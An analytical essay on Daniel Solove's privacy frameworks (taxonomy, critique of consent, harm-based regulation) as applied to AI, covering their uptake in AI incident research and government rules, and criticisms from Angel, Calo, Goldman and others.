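# Daniel Solove's AI Privacy Scholarship: Influence and Criticisms

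## Solove's three frameworks and how they apply to AI

Daniel J. Solove is a law professor at George Washington University and one of the most cited writers on privacy law. Over about twenty-five years, he has developed an account of what privacy is, a critique of laws that rely on people to protect their own privacy, and a proposal for what the law should regulate instead. He has recently applied all three to AI.

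Privacy law here means the rules on how governments and companies may gather, use and share information about people. The European Union has put most of its rules into one statute, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016. The United States has no equivalent, and its rules are spread across the Fourth Amendment (which limits government searches), private lawsuits, dozens of federal statutes and hundreds of state ones. Solove thinks AI mostly enlarges and recombines problems that privacy law was already handling badly. He warns against "AI exceptionalism", which means treating AI's privacy problems as so special that we miss how much they have in common with older ones.

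### The taxonomy of privacy problems

Courts and legislators need some idea of what privacy is before they can protect it. For decades, scholars tried to define it by looking for a feature, or a set of features, that every privacy matter has and nothing else has. Solove surveyed the results in 2002 and concluded that the method was at fault. Definitions narrow enough to be useful leave out some privacy matters, while those broad enough to cover everything people call privacy also cover nearly everything else. If privacy means only keeping secrets, for example, a person walking down a public street has no privacy to lose, however many cameras follow them. The US Supreme Court reasoned in roughly this way in 1976, when it held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the records their bank keeps.

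Solove drew his solution from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who observed that no single feature is common to all games. Board games resemble card games in some respects, and card games resemble ball games in others. The word "game" covers them all because of these overlapping similarities, which Wittgenstein called family resemblances. Solove (2026) explains in *Against Privacy Essentialism*, a recent restatement of the theory, that "privacy" is likewise an umbrella term for a group of related problems, and that examining the problems is more productive than arguing about the word. He calls this the taxonomic approach.

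Solove used social recognition, rather than a definition of privacy, to decide what belonged on his list. He included problems that courts, lawmakers, scholars or the wider culture already treated as privacy problems. He relied most on the law, because a statute or judgment is concrete evidence that a society thought a problem deserved attention. In 1960 William Prosser, a scholar of tort law (the law of civil wrongs), had sorted privacy lawsuits into four types. In *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, which he circulated in 2005 and published in 2006, Solove argued that a scheme built on tort law alone missed most of the field, including constitutional limits on searches, the many privacy statutes and the harms that came with new technology. He revised his own scheme in the book *Understanding Privacy* (2008). It has sixteen problems in four groups, and the short definitions here follow those on his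 blog.

| Group | Problems |
|---|---|
| Information collection | *Surveillance* (watching, listening to or recording someone); *interrogation* (questioning or probing for information) |
| Information processing | *Aggregation* (combining scattered pieces of data about a person); *identification* (linking data to a particular individual); *insecurity* (careless protection of stored data); *secondary use* (using data for a new purpose without consent); *exclusion* (keeping people from knowing about the data others hold on them, or having a say in its use) |
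| Information dissemination | *Breach of confidentiality* (breaking a promise to keep information private); *disclosure* (revealing true information about someone); *exposure* (revealing nudity, grief or bodily functions); *increased accessibility* (making information easier to get at); *blackmail* (threatening to disclose); *appropriation* (using information about someone to serve another's aims); *distortion* (spreading false or misleading information) |
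| Invasion | *Intrusion* (disturbing someone's peace or solitude); *decisional interference* (government incursion into private decisions) |

Solove is clear that no activity on his list is bad in itself. Its inclusion is a reason to weigh its harms against its benefits. Surveillance, for example, can discourage lawful speech, reading and association, and it gives the watchers power they may abuse. Both effects occur in public places as well as private ones, so a court that asks only whether the place was private never weighs them against the benefits. Aggregation raises a similar problem. In 1989 the Supreme Court found a privacy interest in criminal histories compiled by the FBI, even though the individual items came from public records, because a single file reveals more than papers spread over many courthouses. Solove treats that decision as a rare exception in American law.

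### The critique of consent

Most privacy laws give people individual rights and the choice to consent or opt out, then leave them to protect their own privacy. Solove named this approach "privacy self-management" in 2013. In the American version, called notice and choice, a company publishes a notice of what it does with data, and anyone who keeps using the service or doesn't opt out is treated as having agreed. This began in the late 1990s as a voluntary business practice. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, then gave it some force by bringing cases against companies that broke the promises in their notices, though a company that accurately discloses a bad practice has not broken any promise.

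In *Murky Consent*, Solove (2024) collects the reasons this fails. Inaction isn't evidence of agreement. Hardly anyone reads the notices, and nobody could read them all. He cites an estimate by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor that doing so would take about 201 hours a year. By 2018, the notices of the twenty most-used apps averaged 3,964 words, 58% more than those McDonald and Cranor had examined a decade earlier. Shortening notices doesn't help much, because one short enough to read leaves out what a reader needs to judge the risk. AI makes the risk even harder to judge, because what an algorithm does with one person's data depends on patterns in the data of millions of others.

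The GDPR rejects silence as consent and requires an affirmative act, such as ticking a box. Solove agrees that this is better, but he thinks it can't work across the thousands of organisations that hold data on each person. One result is the cookie banner that people click away. He also worries that a recorded click gives a company stronger permission than silence did, so stricter consent rules may embolden it to do more with the data. This is a conjecture about corporate behaviour, but a reasonable one.

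Solove also rejects abolishing consent, because the state would then have to decide on nearly every use of data, including trades that people gladly make. He calls this the consent dilemma. He proposes keeping consent but making it weak. "Murky consent" would give an organisation a limited, revocable licence that holds only while it meets four duties. It must obtain consent by a method that suits the risk, so a posted notice may be enough for a trivial use, while a high-risk use calls for warnings that slow people down. It must not use data in ways that people would not reasonably expect. It must be loyal to them, putting their interests ahead of its own. And it must not create an unreasonable risk of harm to them or to society.

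The duty about expectations would heavily restrict the use of personal data for AI. Under many current laws, a company that wants to train a model on its customers' data can do so by adding a sentence to its privacy notice. *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy* (2025) recounts how Zoom, the video-call company, did this in 2023 and retreated only when the public noticed. Under murky consent, the added sentence would have no effect if customers would not reasonably expect that use, whether they had opted in or merely failed to opt out. Solove wants companies to remain unsure whether such uses are allowed. He argues that data use puts individuals at risk and should put organisations at risk too.

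In *Kafka in the Age of AI and the Futility of Privacy as Control* (2024), Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, contrast an Individual Control Model, which gives people rights over their data, with a Societal Structure Model, which limits what organisations may do with data. Since 2001, Solove had used Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which an unseen court builds a file on a man who can learn almost nothing about it, as an image of powerlessness before databases. Solove and Hartzog add that Kafka's characters submit without being forced and then blame themselves. They expect much the same of people who receive control over their data, who will hand that control straight back even if every manipulative design disappears. In the Tech Policy Press interview *What Kafka Can Teach Us About Privacy in the Age of AI*, Hartzog describes the alternative as baseline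 protections for everyone that do not depend on individual consent.

The novels illustrate the critique, but its empirical support comes from the research on notices and consent. Calling individual control futile is also in some tension with designing a new form of consent. In *Murky Consent*, Solove argues that structural rules should provide most of the protection and that consent should still operate within them, much as drivers choose among cars that must all meet federal safety standards.

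### Regulation by harm and risk

If consent no longer decides which uses of data are lawful, Solove would have harm decide instead, but American courts have been reluctant to recognize privacy harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit reporting agency had wrongly labelled people as terrorists in their credit files. The Supreme Court held that people whose files the agency had not yet sent to anyone could not sue, because they had suffered no concrete injury.

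"Privacy Harms" (2022), which Solove wrote with Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Virginia, aims to give courts a fuller vocabulary for privacy injuries. Its typology has seven main headings: physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship harms. Autonomy, the broadest, covers coercion, manipulation, failure to inform, thwarted expectations, lack of control and the chilling of lawful activity. The typology classifies the injuries, such as a lost job or distress, that follow from the activities listed in Solove's taxonomy, such as aggregation. On this view, the people in the *TransUnion* case had plainly suffered harm. Citron and Solove point out that errors in a file can cost people loans and jobs, and that anyone would reasonably be distressed at being labeled a potential terrorist.

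"Data Is What Data Does" (2024) turns from lawsuits to the design of statutes. The GDPR and many newer laws give extra protection to "sensitive" categories such as health, religion, ethnicity, political opinions and sexual orientation. Solove agrees that some situations need more protection than others, but argues that the type of data is a bad guide to which ones. The categories are somewhat arbitrary and blurred at the edges. More seriously, algorithms can infer sensitive facts from ordinary data, so that a shopping list may reveal a pregnancy. If a legislature counts everything that could reveal a sensitive fact, nearly all personal data becomes sensitive and the category no longer distinguishes anything, but if it counts only explicit statements, the protection is easy to get around. Solove would have the law focus on what an organisation does with data, and set its duties in proportion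 to the harm that the use causes or risks.

### The 2025 roadmap

*Artificial Intelligence and Privacy* organizes these ideas into what Solove describes as a roadmap. He goes through the places where AI strains existing law in sequence and says which approaches he expects to fail at each. He says he is "not proposing a model law" and takes no position on whether legislatures should pass new AI statutes or amend old privacy ones.

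Solove begins with the law's architecture. Drawing on his consent critique and harm approach, he argues that the law should rely less on individual control and more on duties that scale with risk. He considers the EU's AI Act, which bans some systems and regulates others by tier of risk, a step in the right direction. The roadmap then follows data through an AI system. Collection covers scraping (the automated harvesting of websites) and the fictional consent behind data that companies gather from their own users. Generation covers inferences about people, deepfakes, and chatbots that pass for human. On decisions about people, Solove argues that the standard privacy right to correct false records does not help against predictions. A prediction that someone will commit a crime is neither true nor false yet, so she has nothing to correct. He then takes up surveillance and identification, and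 finally oversight and enforcement. One strong remedy is to order a company to delete a model trained on improperly collected data, as the Federal Trade Commission did to Everalbum in 2021, but Solove finds it hard to imagine any regulator doing that to OpenAI.

Surveillance, identification and aggregation, all categories from Solove's old taxonomy, reappear throughout. He does not settle who should assess an AI system's risks, whether the assessments should be public, or whether review should come before or after release. He also does not say how anyone could assess a general-purpose model with countless possible uses.

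### A hypothetical hiring tool

A hypothetical case shows how the frameworks address different parts of a privacy problem. An employer buys a screening tool that scrapes applicants' public posts. One applicant, Dana, has posted for years on a running forum and a photo site. The tool uses the races she stopped entering, the times she posts and the meals she photographs to infer that she probably has a chronic illness. It ranks her below candidates with similar experience, and she gets no interview or explanation.

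A notice-and-choice law would do little about this. The forum notified users that posts were public, and Dana did not opt out. The tool's maker never dealt with her, so she had no chance to choose. Several state statutes, including California's, exempt information that people have made available to the general public themselves. And Dana never disclosed an illness to anyone, so a law that focuses on data collection can easily miss a fact that the tool inferred.

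A regulator using the taxonomy would find at least four problems in the same facts. The tool aggregates posts that reveal little individually. It puts them to a secondary use, since Dana wrote them for other runners. It excludes her, because she does not know that the inference exists and cannot respond to it. If the inference is wrong, passing it to the employer is distortion. Interrogation is arguably a fifth problem. A chart of the taxonomy, *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, illustrates it with a job interviewer who asks about marital status. The tool obtains that kind of answer without anyone asking, so a rule about what interviewers may ask would not cover it. These problems do not prove that the employer acted wrongly, but they show what the regulator has to weigh. They also call for different remedies. Telling Dana about the inference, for example, would help with exclusion but not aggregation.

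Suppose the employer adds a box to its application form that says "We may review public information about you," and Dana ticks it because she wants the job. A conventional consent rule might well allow the review. Under the murky consent approach, her consent would probably fail, since few people expect an employer to receive a guess about their health based on their posts on a running forum, and the risk to applicants is hard to call reasonable. The duty of loyalty fits less well, because an employer choosing among applicants for one job cannot put each applicant's interests ahead of its own. If the tool's maker never asks for consent, the four duties don't apply to it. Only a Societal Structure rule would, because it binds the company whether or not Dana consented.

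Harm and risk regulation starts from how data is used. Dana lost a chance at a job, which is an economic harm, and she lost it because of a suspected illness, which is discrimination. The tool also thwarted her expectations about her own posts. These harms arise whether the inference is right or wrong. A sensitive-data rule might cover the health label the tool produced, but not the race results and photographs it used, which belong to no protected category. A duty tied to risk would apply earlier, by requiring someone to examine the tool before it ranked any applicants. Under most existing laws, the organisation that wants to use the tool would do this itself, which Solove compares to asking the fox to assess the danger to the chickens.

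## Where AI research and policy have used the frameworks

Nobody seriously disputes Solove's standing among privacy scholars. Even María Angel and Ryan Calo, two legal scholars who want the field to abandon his approach, call his influence on the field extraordinary. His influence on AI research and policy is harder to judge because people often reach similar ideas independently, so a resemblance to his work is very weak evidence. The best evidence is that someone has built their own work on one of his frameworks. A citation in support of a particular claim is weaker evidence, but it at least shows that the writer knew of his work.

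Solove compiled the taxonomy largely from problems that courts and legislatures already recognized, so the law would look something like it even if no judge had read him. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), for example, the Supreme Court held that people can have a reasonable expectation of privacy in records of their movements, even in public, partly because such records reveal their family, political, religious and sexual associations. Solove writes that the Court had finally recognized the problem of aggregation under the Fourth Amendment. But the Court had accepted the same idea in a 1989 case about FBI records, well before he wrote about it.

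### Sorting AI incidents with the taxonomy

The clearest adoption of Solove's frameworks is in human-computer interaction research. In *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (2024, first posted in 2023), Lee, Yang and colleagues used his 2006 taxonomy as a baseline of privacy problems from before modern AI to examine what modern AI changes about privacy.

The study took its incidents from the AIAAIC repository, a public database of AI controversies curated by journalism professionals. In August 2023 the repository held 1,049 cases, of which 364 were tagged as privacy-related. Two researchers read the linked material for all 364 and excluded 21 that did not involve AI and 33 that posed no privacy risk to users, which left 310. They also checked a random tenth of the untagged cases (69) and found privacy risks in 11, bringing the total to 321 incidents.

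One researcher then coded 132 incidents, adjusting Solove's definitions to fit them, and a second coded the same incidents until the two agreed. To test the result, each separately coded another 65. Their average Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.94. One of them coded the remaining 124 alone. For every incident, the two also discussed whether and how AI had changed the risk. They said AI *created* a risk if it was a fundamental enabler, as with deepfake pornography, and *worsened* a risk with another root cause if it increased the scale, scope, frequency or intensity. Otherwise they recorded no meaningful change.

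Most incidents involved more than one risk, so the counts in this table add up to far more than 321.

| Risk | Incidents | What AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 160 | Worsened 154, left 6 unchanged |
| Surveillance | 150 | Worsened 134, left 16 unchanged |
| Exclusion | 149 | Worsened 73, left 76 unchanged |
| Identification | 124 | Created new forms |
| Aggregation | 49 | Created new forms |
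| Disclosure | 45 | Created 14, worsened 14, left 17 unchanged |
| Secondary use | 39 | Worsened 33, left 6 unchanged |
| Phrenology/physiognomy (not in Solove's list) | 27 | Created the category |
| Increased accessibility | 23 | Worsened |
| Distortion (now including appropriation) | 20 | Created new forms |
| Exposure | 17 | Created new forms |
| Insecurity | 17 | Worsened 5, left 12 unchanged |

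Lee and colleagues found that AI created or worsened at least one privacy risk in 298 of the 321 incidents, or about 93%. Counted individually, the risks total 820, and AI left at least 133 of them unchanged, about one in six. Most of those were exclusion risks. In one case, a short-term rental company secretly used people's social media posts to score how trustworthy they were as guests. Lee and colleagues judged that the secrecy would have been the same problem without AI.

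The 93% figure also comes from a database of AI controversies, which includes cases because someone thought the AI was worth reporting. The share among ordinary AI products could be a good deal lower. The database's privacy tags also miss cases. Of 69 untagged cases checked, 11 involved privacy, so the unchecked ones probably include around a hundred more. Lee and colleagues stopped checking because the 11 showed no new kinds of risk, which is a fair reason to trust the list of categories but less of a reason to trust the percentages.

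The distinction between risks that AI creates and risks that it worsens is also shaky. Lee and colleagues give identifying people from low-quality images as an example of worsening when they define their terms, but later count it among the new risks that AI creates. The combined figure of 93% does not depend on this distinction, but any claim about how much of AI's effect on privacy is new does.

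"Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More!" changed Solove's list in three ways. It merged appropriation into distortion, because the two always occurred together in the incidents it studied, typically when someone faked a real person's voice or face. It found no incidents of interrogation, blackmail, breach of confidentiality or decisional interference, and set those four aside as risks that AI might affect later. It also added phrenology/physiognomy, the use of AI to infer someone's personality, emotions or social attributes from their body. Examples include a model that purported to tell gay people from straight people by their photographs, and a voice-analysis system that lenders and health insurers used to judge whether applicants were being deceptive.

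Lee and colleagues kept this new category separate from aggregation for two reasons. Aggregation usually combines facts that people know about and partly control, such as what they buy, whereas people don't choose their faces. The inferences in the new category also have no sound basis. One could still file many of these cases under aggregation or distortion, since a false guess about someone's character is misleading information about them once it is passed on. The addition is consistent with Solove's theory, because he describes the taxonomy as a starting point and its categories as open to revision.

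Eleven of the twelve final categories are Solove's, which fits his view that AI mostly enlarges and recombines old problems. I'd be wary of relying on this too heavily, though, because researchers who start with a list of categories tend to find them.

A study that built its categories from the incidents alone would be a stronger test. The result also depends heavily on how broadly the categories are defined. Deepfake pornography counts as exposure here, so the same case can be evidence both that AI creates new privacy risks and that the old categories still work.

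The taxonomy proved useful for showing what technical fixes leave out. Engineers often call a system "privacy-preserving" if it uses federated learning, which trains a shared model without pooling raw data, or differential privacy, which limits what a model's output can reveal about any one person. Lee and colleagues point out that a developer could use federated learning to build a model that supposedly identifies criminals by their faces. The model would still make baseless inferences about people and share them without consent.

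### Later research

Lee and several of the same colleagues have since turned the twelve risks into a tool for product teams. Companies normally rely on privacy experts to write privacy impact assessments, which are reports on how a product might harm people's privacy and what to do about it. Engineers often have a much narrower idea of privacy. Solove cites interviews by the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who found that many technologists equated privacy with notice and choice, or confused it with security.

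*Privy* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that guides people without privacy training through the assessment. Users describe a product idea and list its intended and unintended uses. They then consider how each of the twelve risks might arise, rate its relevance and severity, and propose ways to reduce it. The researchers tested two versions with 24 AI practitioners, one a plain document template and the other with suggestions from a language model. Thirteen independent privacy experts judged the resulting assessments to be high quality, with better results from the language-model version.

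The study does use Solove's categories, though indirectly, through the 2024 paper. But both groups worked with the same list of risks, so the comparison shows the value of the language model, not the taxonomy. The study also tested product ideas, and a team that writes a good assessment may still ship the product unchanged.

Recent papers on AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, also cite Solove, but these citations are not evidence of adoption on the scale of the incident study. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cites his 2025 article when discussing privacy risks, some of which agents inherit from the language models they run on. It then discusses a newer concern, that an agent used for both work and private life may carry information from one to the other. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) lists his 2006 taxonomy in its references.

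Billiris, Gill and Bandara (2025) took a different starting point for their taxonomy of AI privacy risks. In *Privacy in the Age of AI*, they reviewed 45 studies and identified 19 risks, which they grouped by whether the problem arises in the dataset, the model, the infrastructure or the people inside the organisation. The risks include unprotected storage, insecure settings and models that memorize their training data. Most would fit under insecurity, one of Solove's sixteen headings, and surveillance is not listed as a risk. A company that used only this list could therefore conclude that a well-secured system for watching its workers had few privacy problems.

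### Citations in government documents

Policy documents cite Solove more narrowly than his reputation might suggest. Despite its title, the Federal Trade Commission's *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022) is a request for public comment on whether the agency should make new rules. It cites his 2013 article on privacy self-management twice, once for the claim that most people do not understand the market for their data and once for the claim that average consumers cannot read many privacy notices. Both footnotes also cite other scholars.

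In the same passage, the FTC suggests that, given the scale of these practices, individual consent "may be irrelevant". That is very close to Solove's position, but the sentence has no footnote. The FTC also observes that newer privacy laws had already shifted some of their emphasis from notice and consent to defaults, accountability and restrictions on certain practices, and it gives European, Canadian, Brazilian and state laws as examples. So his critique of consent did reach the agency, as part of a broader body of scholarship and law favoring less reliance on consent.

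More recently, the California Privacy Protection Agency drew on "Risk and Anxiety", a 2018 article by Citron and Solove about the harm that data breaches cause. The agency's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024) for proposed rules on risk assessments and automated decisions cites the article in four footnotes. The citations support the claims that privacy's benefits are hard to price, that identity theft causes fear and anxiety, that intangible harms can exceed those associated with physical injury, and that breach victims become easier targets for further scams. Citron and Solove had written the article to criticize courts for treating such harms inconsistently, so a regulator's acceptance of their argument is a modest success for them.

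Those citations concern breaches, but the parts of the proposal closest to Solove's views on AI rest on other sources. The agency proposed that businesses assess the risks before using personal information to train certain kinds of AI, including systems that could make significant decisions about people, identify them or generate deepfakes. To support this, it cited mostly press reports, technical research and official warnings, including a 2023 FBI warning about criminals using deepfakes to extort money. Such extortion is blackmail, one of the four categories for which Lee and colleagues found no incidents, so its absence from their results reflects the limits of the database they used.

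As proposed, the rules would also have barred a business from processing personal information if the risks to privacy outweighed the benefits. This looks a lot like harm and risk regulation, but California had other sources for the idea. In 2020, four years before Solove published "Data Is What Data Does," a ballot measure directed the California Privacy Protection Agency to write rules on risk assessments. The agency says it wanted to bring the state into line with fifteen other states and the EU. The proposal also departs from Solove's program, because the agency presents greater consumer control as a central benefit and would have each business assess itself, with outside experts optional.

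The final CCPA regulations cover automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. Their obligations begin to apply on 1 January 2026, according to the *CCPA Regulations Issue Brief* (2025) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

Colorado's privacy rules overlap with Citron and Solove's typology, but the overlap is weak evidence of influence. The Colorado Department of Law's *Code of Colorado Regulations* lists harms that a company may consider when it assesses a risky use of data. They include harms to free speech and association, and "intellectual privacy harms", such as negative inferences about people based on what they read. The typology also covers the chilling of lawful activity, but the regulation uses different labels, and its drafters could have been concerned about free speech without drawing on privacy scholarship.

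### What legislatures enacted

Solove's influence is harder to show in statutes, and much of the evidence against it comes from Solove himself. The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, passed five years after he published his critique of privacy self-management, became a model for many other states. Solove complains that it focuses on the sale and sharing of data and does too little about harm from collecting and using data that is never sold or shared. He says the vast majority of the state laws that followed have the same focus, and many privacy laws exempt publicly available data.

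His description is a little too bleak, though. He acknowledges in a footnote to the same article that nearly all state privacy laws require risk assessments, which do look at how a company uses data. Legislatures have therefore added some risk-based regulation to laws that still depend heavily on individual choice. The EU's GDPR required similar assessments from the start, so it is at least as plausible a source for the idea as Solove's writing.

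Laws on neural data, meaning data about activity in the nervous system, follow the older pattern more closely. *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (Solove, 2026) finds that most of the recent state measures simply add neural data to an existing list of sensitive data. Solove considers this protection necessary but far from sufficient. Many of the definitions cover only the brain and spinal cord, not the body's other nerves. Even with a better definition, a law that protects brain scans would not cover an app that infers depression from someone's typing. Legislatures are still adding to the list of sensitive data, but they move slowly, and Solove's argument against such categories is fairly new.

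Rules against dark patterns are the best counterexample. A dark pattern is an interface that substantially undermines a user's ability to choose freely, such as a website that makes "accept" easy to find and "refuse" hard. Manipulation was not on Solove's original list of sixteen problems, but he and Citron included it in their 2022 typology of harms. Several legislatures have included protections against dark patterns in privacy statutes. Solove sees this as a success for a broad view of privacy, but concedes that nobody can know whether separate laws against manipulation would have appeared anyway.

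There are reasons to doubt that his work was the cause. The FTC traces its actions against such designs to at least 2011, when it reached a settlement with Facebook over buried privacy settings. It cites Ryan Calo on the wider question of how companies steer people online, and Calo now argues that Solove's concept of privacy has grown too broad. The rules also fit only part of Solove's program, because they make consent harder to manipulate but still leave people to protect themselves one choice at a time.

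## Whether privacy is the right category for AI's harms

A regulator who uses Solove's taxonomy looks for problems that resemble the ones people already call privacy problems. In *Distinguishing Privacy Law* (2024), María Angel and Ryan Calo argue that this method no longer serves the field, in large part because of algorithms. Over twenty years, privacy scholars have taken up price discrimination, social scoring, targeted advertising, disinformation and automated hiring. Angel and Calo think the field learned a lot this way but can no longer explain why a biased algorithm is a privacy problem while a fake news screenshot on TikTok isn't.

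Classifying a harm as a privacy problem has practical consequences. Angel and Calo suggest, for example, that the Federal Trade Commission may be the better agency for violations of information privacy, while the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division knows more about discrimination.

### Who decides what counts

Solove chose the sixteen problems in his 2006 taxonomy because they had gained social recognition. Angel and Calo ask whose recognition counts and how much is enough. They test his method on two problems missing from the taxonomy. Algorithmic discrimination is the unequal treatment of marginalized groups through profiling or the misuse of their data. Algorithmic manipulation is the use of personal data and behavioural science to steer people's choices in ways that bypass their judgment. Both appear in Citron and Solove's 2022 typology of harms.

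Neither problem was new in 2006. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum had published a study of bias in computer systems ten years earlier. The legal scholar Arthur Miller had warned in the early 1970s that predicting people's behaviour by computer could lead to attempts to manipulate them, and in 2003 Tal Zarsky discussed both manipulation and discrimination as part of the privacy debate over data mining. Angel and Calo conclude that the two were later accepted as privacy problems because more of the right people had started talking about them. They worry that such a test favours whoever already has standing in legal academia, which has traditionally been white and male.

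Other problems are still not on the list. Scholars have written since at least 1993 about governments using databases to decide welfare claims without fair procedures, and for many years about "filter bubbles", in which personalized content narrows what people see. Both can depend on personal data as much as manipulation does, but the list has no criterion for including or excluding them. Calo (2010), in *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm*, had already criticized the taxonomy for lacking a "limiting principle" for ruling harms out and a "rule of recognition" for identifying new ones.

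Solove replies that there is no higher authority on the meaning of privacy. He started with the problems that society recognized and extends the taxonomy by analogy, much as a judge decides whether a new case resembles an old one. Anyone may propose an addition by showing a useful resemblance. He therefore regards the addition of manipulation as the method working properly. He concedes that he would change the taxonomy today, probably by adding problems and possibly by splitting some existing ones, though he doesn't say which.

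This concession does little damage to his theory, because he always called the list provisional, but it matters more to people who use the list. The twelve AI risks that Lee and colleagues derived from it don't include discrimination or manipulation. A product team that works through those twelve won't be prompted to consider either by name, even though privacy scholars accepted both categories years earlier.

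The appeal to analogy is also incomplete. Almost any two problems resemble each other in some way, so someone still has to say which resemblances matter. Solove answers that it makes sense to group problems when a tool for solving one might help with another. This criterion is better than social recognition, but it makes every addition to the category a prediction about what will be useful.

### Conflicts inside the category

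Angel and Calo also object that a wide category hides conflicts between values. Checking an AI system for bias can mean giving outsiders access to personal data. If bias and access are both privacy problems, the regulator has to weigh one privacy interest against another. The law professor David Pozen calls these conflicts "privacy-privacy tradeoffs". He warns that recognizing more privacy claims makes them more likely, and that pluralist theories offer no ranking to resolve them.

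Companies can exploit the confusion. In 2021 Meta cited its users' privacy when it shut down the accounts of New York University researchers studying misinformation on Facebook, although the users had volunteered the data. The problem is also older than computers. Feminist scholars such as Catharine MacKinnon have long argued that respect for the private sphere shielded domestic abuse from the law.

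Solove mostly accepts Pozen's observation that privacy covers interests that can conflict, but doesn't see why it counts against a broad category. "Liberty" and "free speech" also cover conflicting interests, and people don't resolve those conflicts by renaming one of the interests. He says his taxonomy never implied that all the problems it lists matter equally, and that he didn't design it to rank them.

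Solove has the stronger argument here. Even if everyone agreed that bias was not a privacy problem, the auditor would still need the data, and the people in it could still object. Angel and Calo's proposal doesn't include a ranking either. Solove's taxonomy even helps a little with cases like Meta's, because a regulator could ask the company which of the sixteen problems the researchers were causing, and to whom.

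### Whether a broad idea of privacy reduces protection

The most serious charge is that courts will give a harm less weight once someone calls it a privacy harm. Calo compares this to a doctor mistaking heartburn for a burn and prescribing ointment. His main examples are the Supreme Court decisions that protected contraception, abortion and gay sex. He thinks these cases were about liberty or equality, and that relying on privacy let the courts avoid saying so. Angel and Calo add *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), in which the Court ended the constitutional right to abortion and remarked that the Constitution does not mention privacy.

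Solove thinks the danger is an idea of privacy that is too narrow, rather than too broad. In his experience, courts and legislatures protect too little for this reason, as in the *TransUnion* case. He writes that he "can't think of instances" where an overly inclusive idea led to less protection, and that Angel and Calo have not provided any.

They did offer *Dobbs* as an example, which Solove's reply doesn't discuss, but it is a weak one. The Court had tied abortion to privacy in 1973, decades before Solove's taxonomy. The *Dobbs* majority also rejected arguments from liberty and equality, so basing the right on something other than privacy probably wouldn't have saved it.

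Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, argues in *Privacy Law Is Devouring Internet Law* (2023) that Solove's taxonomy has "no natural boundary", so privacy experts end up making policy on subjects they don't understand. His example is California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, a 2022 law on online services that children are likely to use. Goldman considers it a speech regulation presented as a privacy law. He adds that it would make privacy worse, because sites would need intrusive age checks to find out which users are children.

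Solove quotes this blog post and answers its point about expertise. If a question has a privacy dimension, he says, privacy experts are competent to deal with that dimension. He does not address the California law.

A federal district court blocked the law, and the dispute had reached the Ninth Circuit appeals court by February 2024, when Techdirt's *The Copia Institute Tells The Ninth Circuit* (2024) argued against the law. That August, the Ninth Circuit upheld the block on a central part, which required companies to report on and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful material, and sent the rest back to the district court. In March 2025, the district court blocked the whole law again.

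This does not quite refute Solove. The age checks never took effect, so they could not do the damage Goldman feared. Goldman also calls the law's privacy purpose a pretext, and legislators who want a pretext are unlikely to give it up just because law professors have agreed on a narrower definition of privacy. But the law also contained ordinary data protections for children, such as private settings by default, and the court's order blocked those along with the rules about content. That left children with less protection than a plain data law might have given them. Solove's claim is plausible for judges deciding whether someone has suffered a privacy harm, but it is too strong for legislators, who can use a broad idea of privacy to put rules that would survive in court into the same statute as rules that won't.

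### Angel and Calo's alternative

Angel and Calo propose three conditions for a privacy problem: someone must make an observation, the observation must expose people to an unbalanced information relationship, and it must leave them vulnerable or powerless. Anyone could use these conditions to argue that something is a privacy problem without waiting for professors and judges to agree.

Solove calls this "privacy essentialism", which is only partly fair. Angel and Calo say they are not looking for a single definition, but they also suggest marking out the field by asking what privacy is for. The label better fits law professor Jeffrey Bellin's *Pure Privacy* (2021), which defines privacy as the absence of information about us in other people's minds. Solove responds that this describes disclosure, one of his sixteen problems, and leaves out much of the rest.

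Solove makes a similar objection to the three conditions. If a man posts his ex-wife's secrets online, he hasn't observed anything new, and two people who know each other's secrets don't obviously have an unbalanced relationship. The definition therefore seems to exclude one of the most familiar privacy violations. He also complains that Angel and Calo never say what "observation" means, or whether a machine can do it.

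Calo addressed some of this in 2010, when he argued that privacy harm can occur without any human observer. He also divided nearly all privacy harms into two kinds: the unwelcome sense of being watched, and the use of information against the person it concerns when they did not expect it or could not refuse. The second kind fits AI well. The hiring tool described earlier used Dana's running posts against her, and she had no reason to expect it.

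The 2024 definition covers her case only if scoring old posts counts as observing her. But on that reading, almost any use of personal data is an observation, and the definition excludes very little. A narrower reading misses much of what AI does, because inferences usually come from data that someone has already collected. On this point, the 2024 definition is weaker than Calo's own earlier proposal.

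### Whether AI's privacy problems are new

Privacy, even broadly defined, could still be the wrong category for AI's harms if AI creates problems unlike any the category already covers. Solove argues against AI exceptionalism on the grounds that AI systems gather and process personal data as computers have done for decades, now with more data, more computing power and better analysis. He compares passing an AI statute on top of weak privacy law to adding a storey to a building with bad foundations. He even finds some support in Calo, whom he quotes as writing in 2017 that nearly every AI technique then in use was decades old.

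Solove accepts that AI raises issues that need special consideration and that its effects on privacy may reach unprecedented levels.

Solove cites two authors who see AI as a bigger break from the past than he does. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, calls it a "transformative meta-technology" in *The Coming Wave* (2023), and the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a specialized agency in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). Neither was replying to Solove, and their views are compatible with his, since a technology can be revolutionary and still cause familiar kinds of privacy problems.

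Cynthia Dwork and Deirdre Mulligan pose a closer challenge, which Angel and Calo take up. In a 2013 essay called *It's Not Privacy, and It's Not Fair*, they argued that privacy controls and transparency do not fix the harm of sorting people into groups. They held that someone who sees a narrower range of views because of an algorithm has lost something other than privacy. A year later, Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz took a middle position, proposing the term "predictive privacy harms" for injuries that may lie outside the usual boundaries of privacy but still come from collecting and using data about a person.

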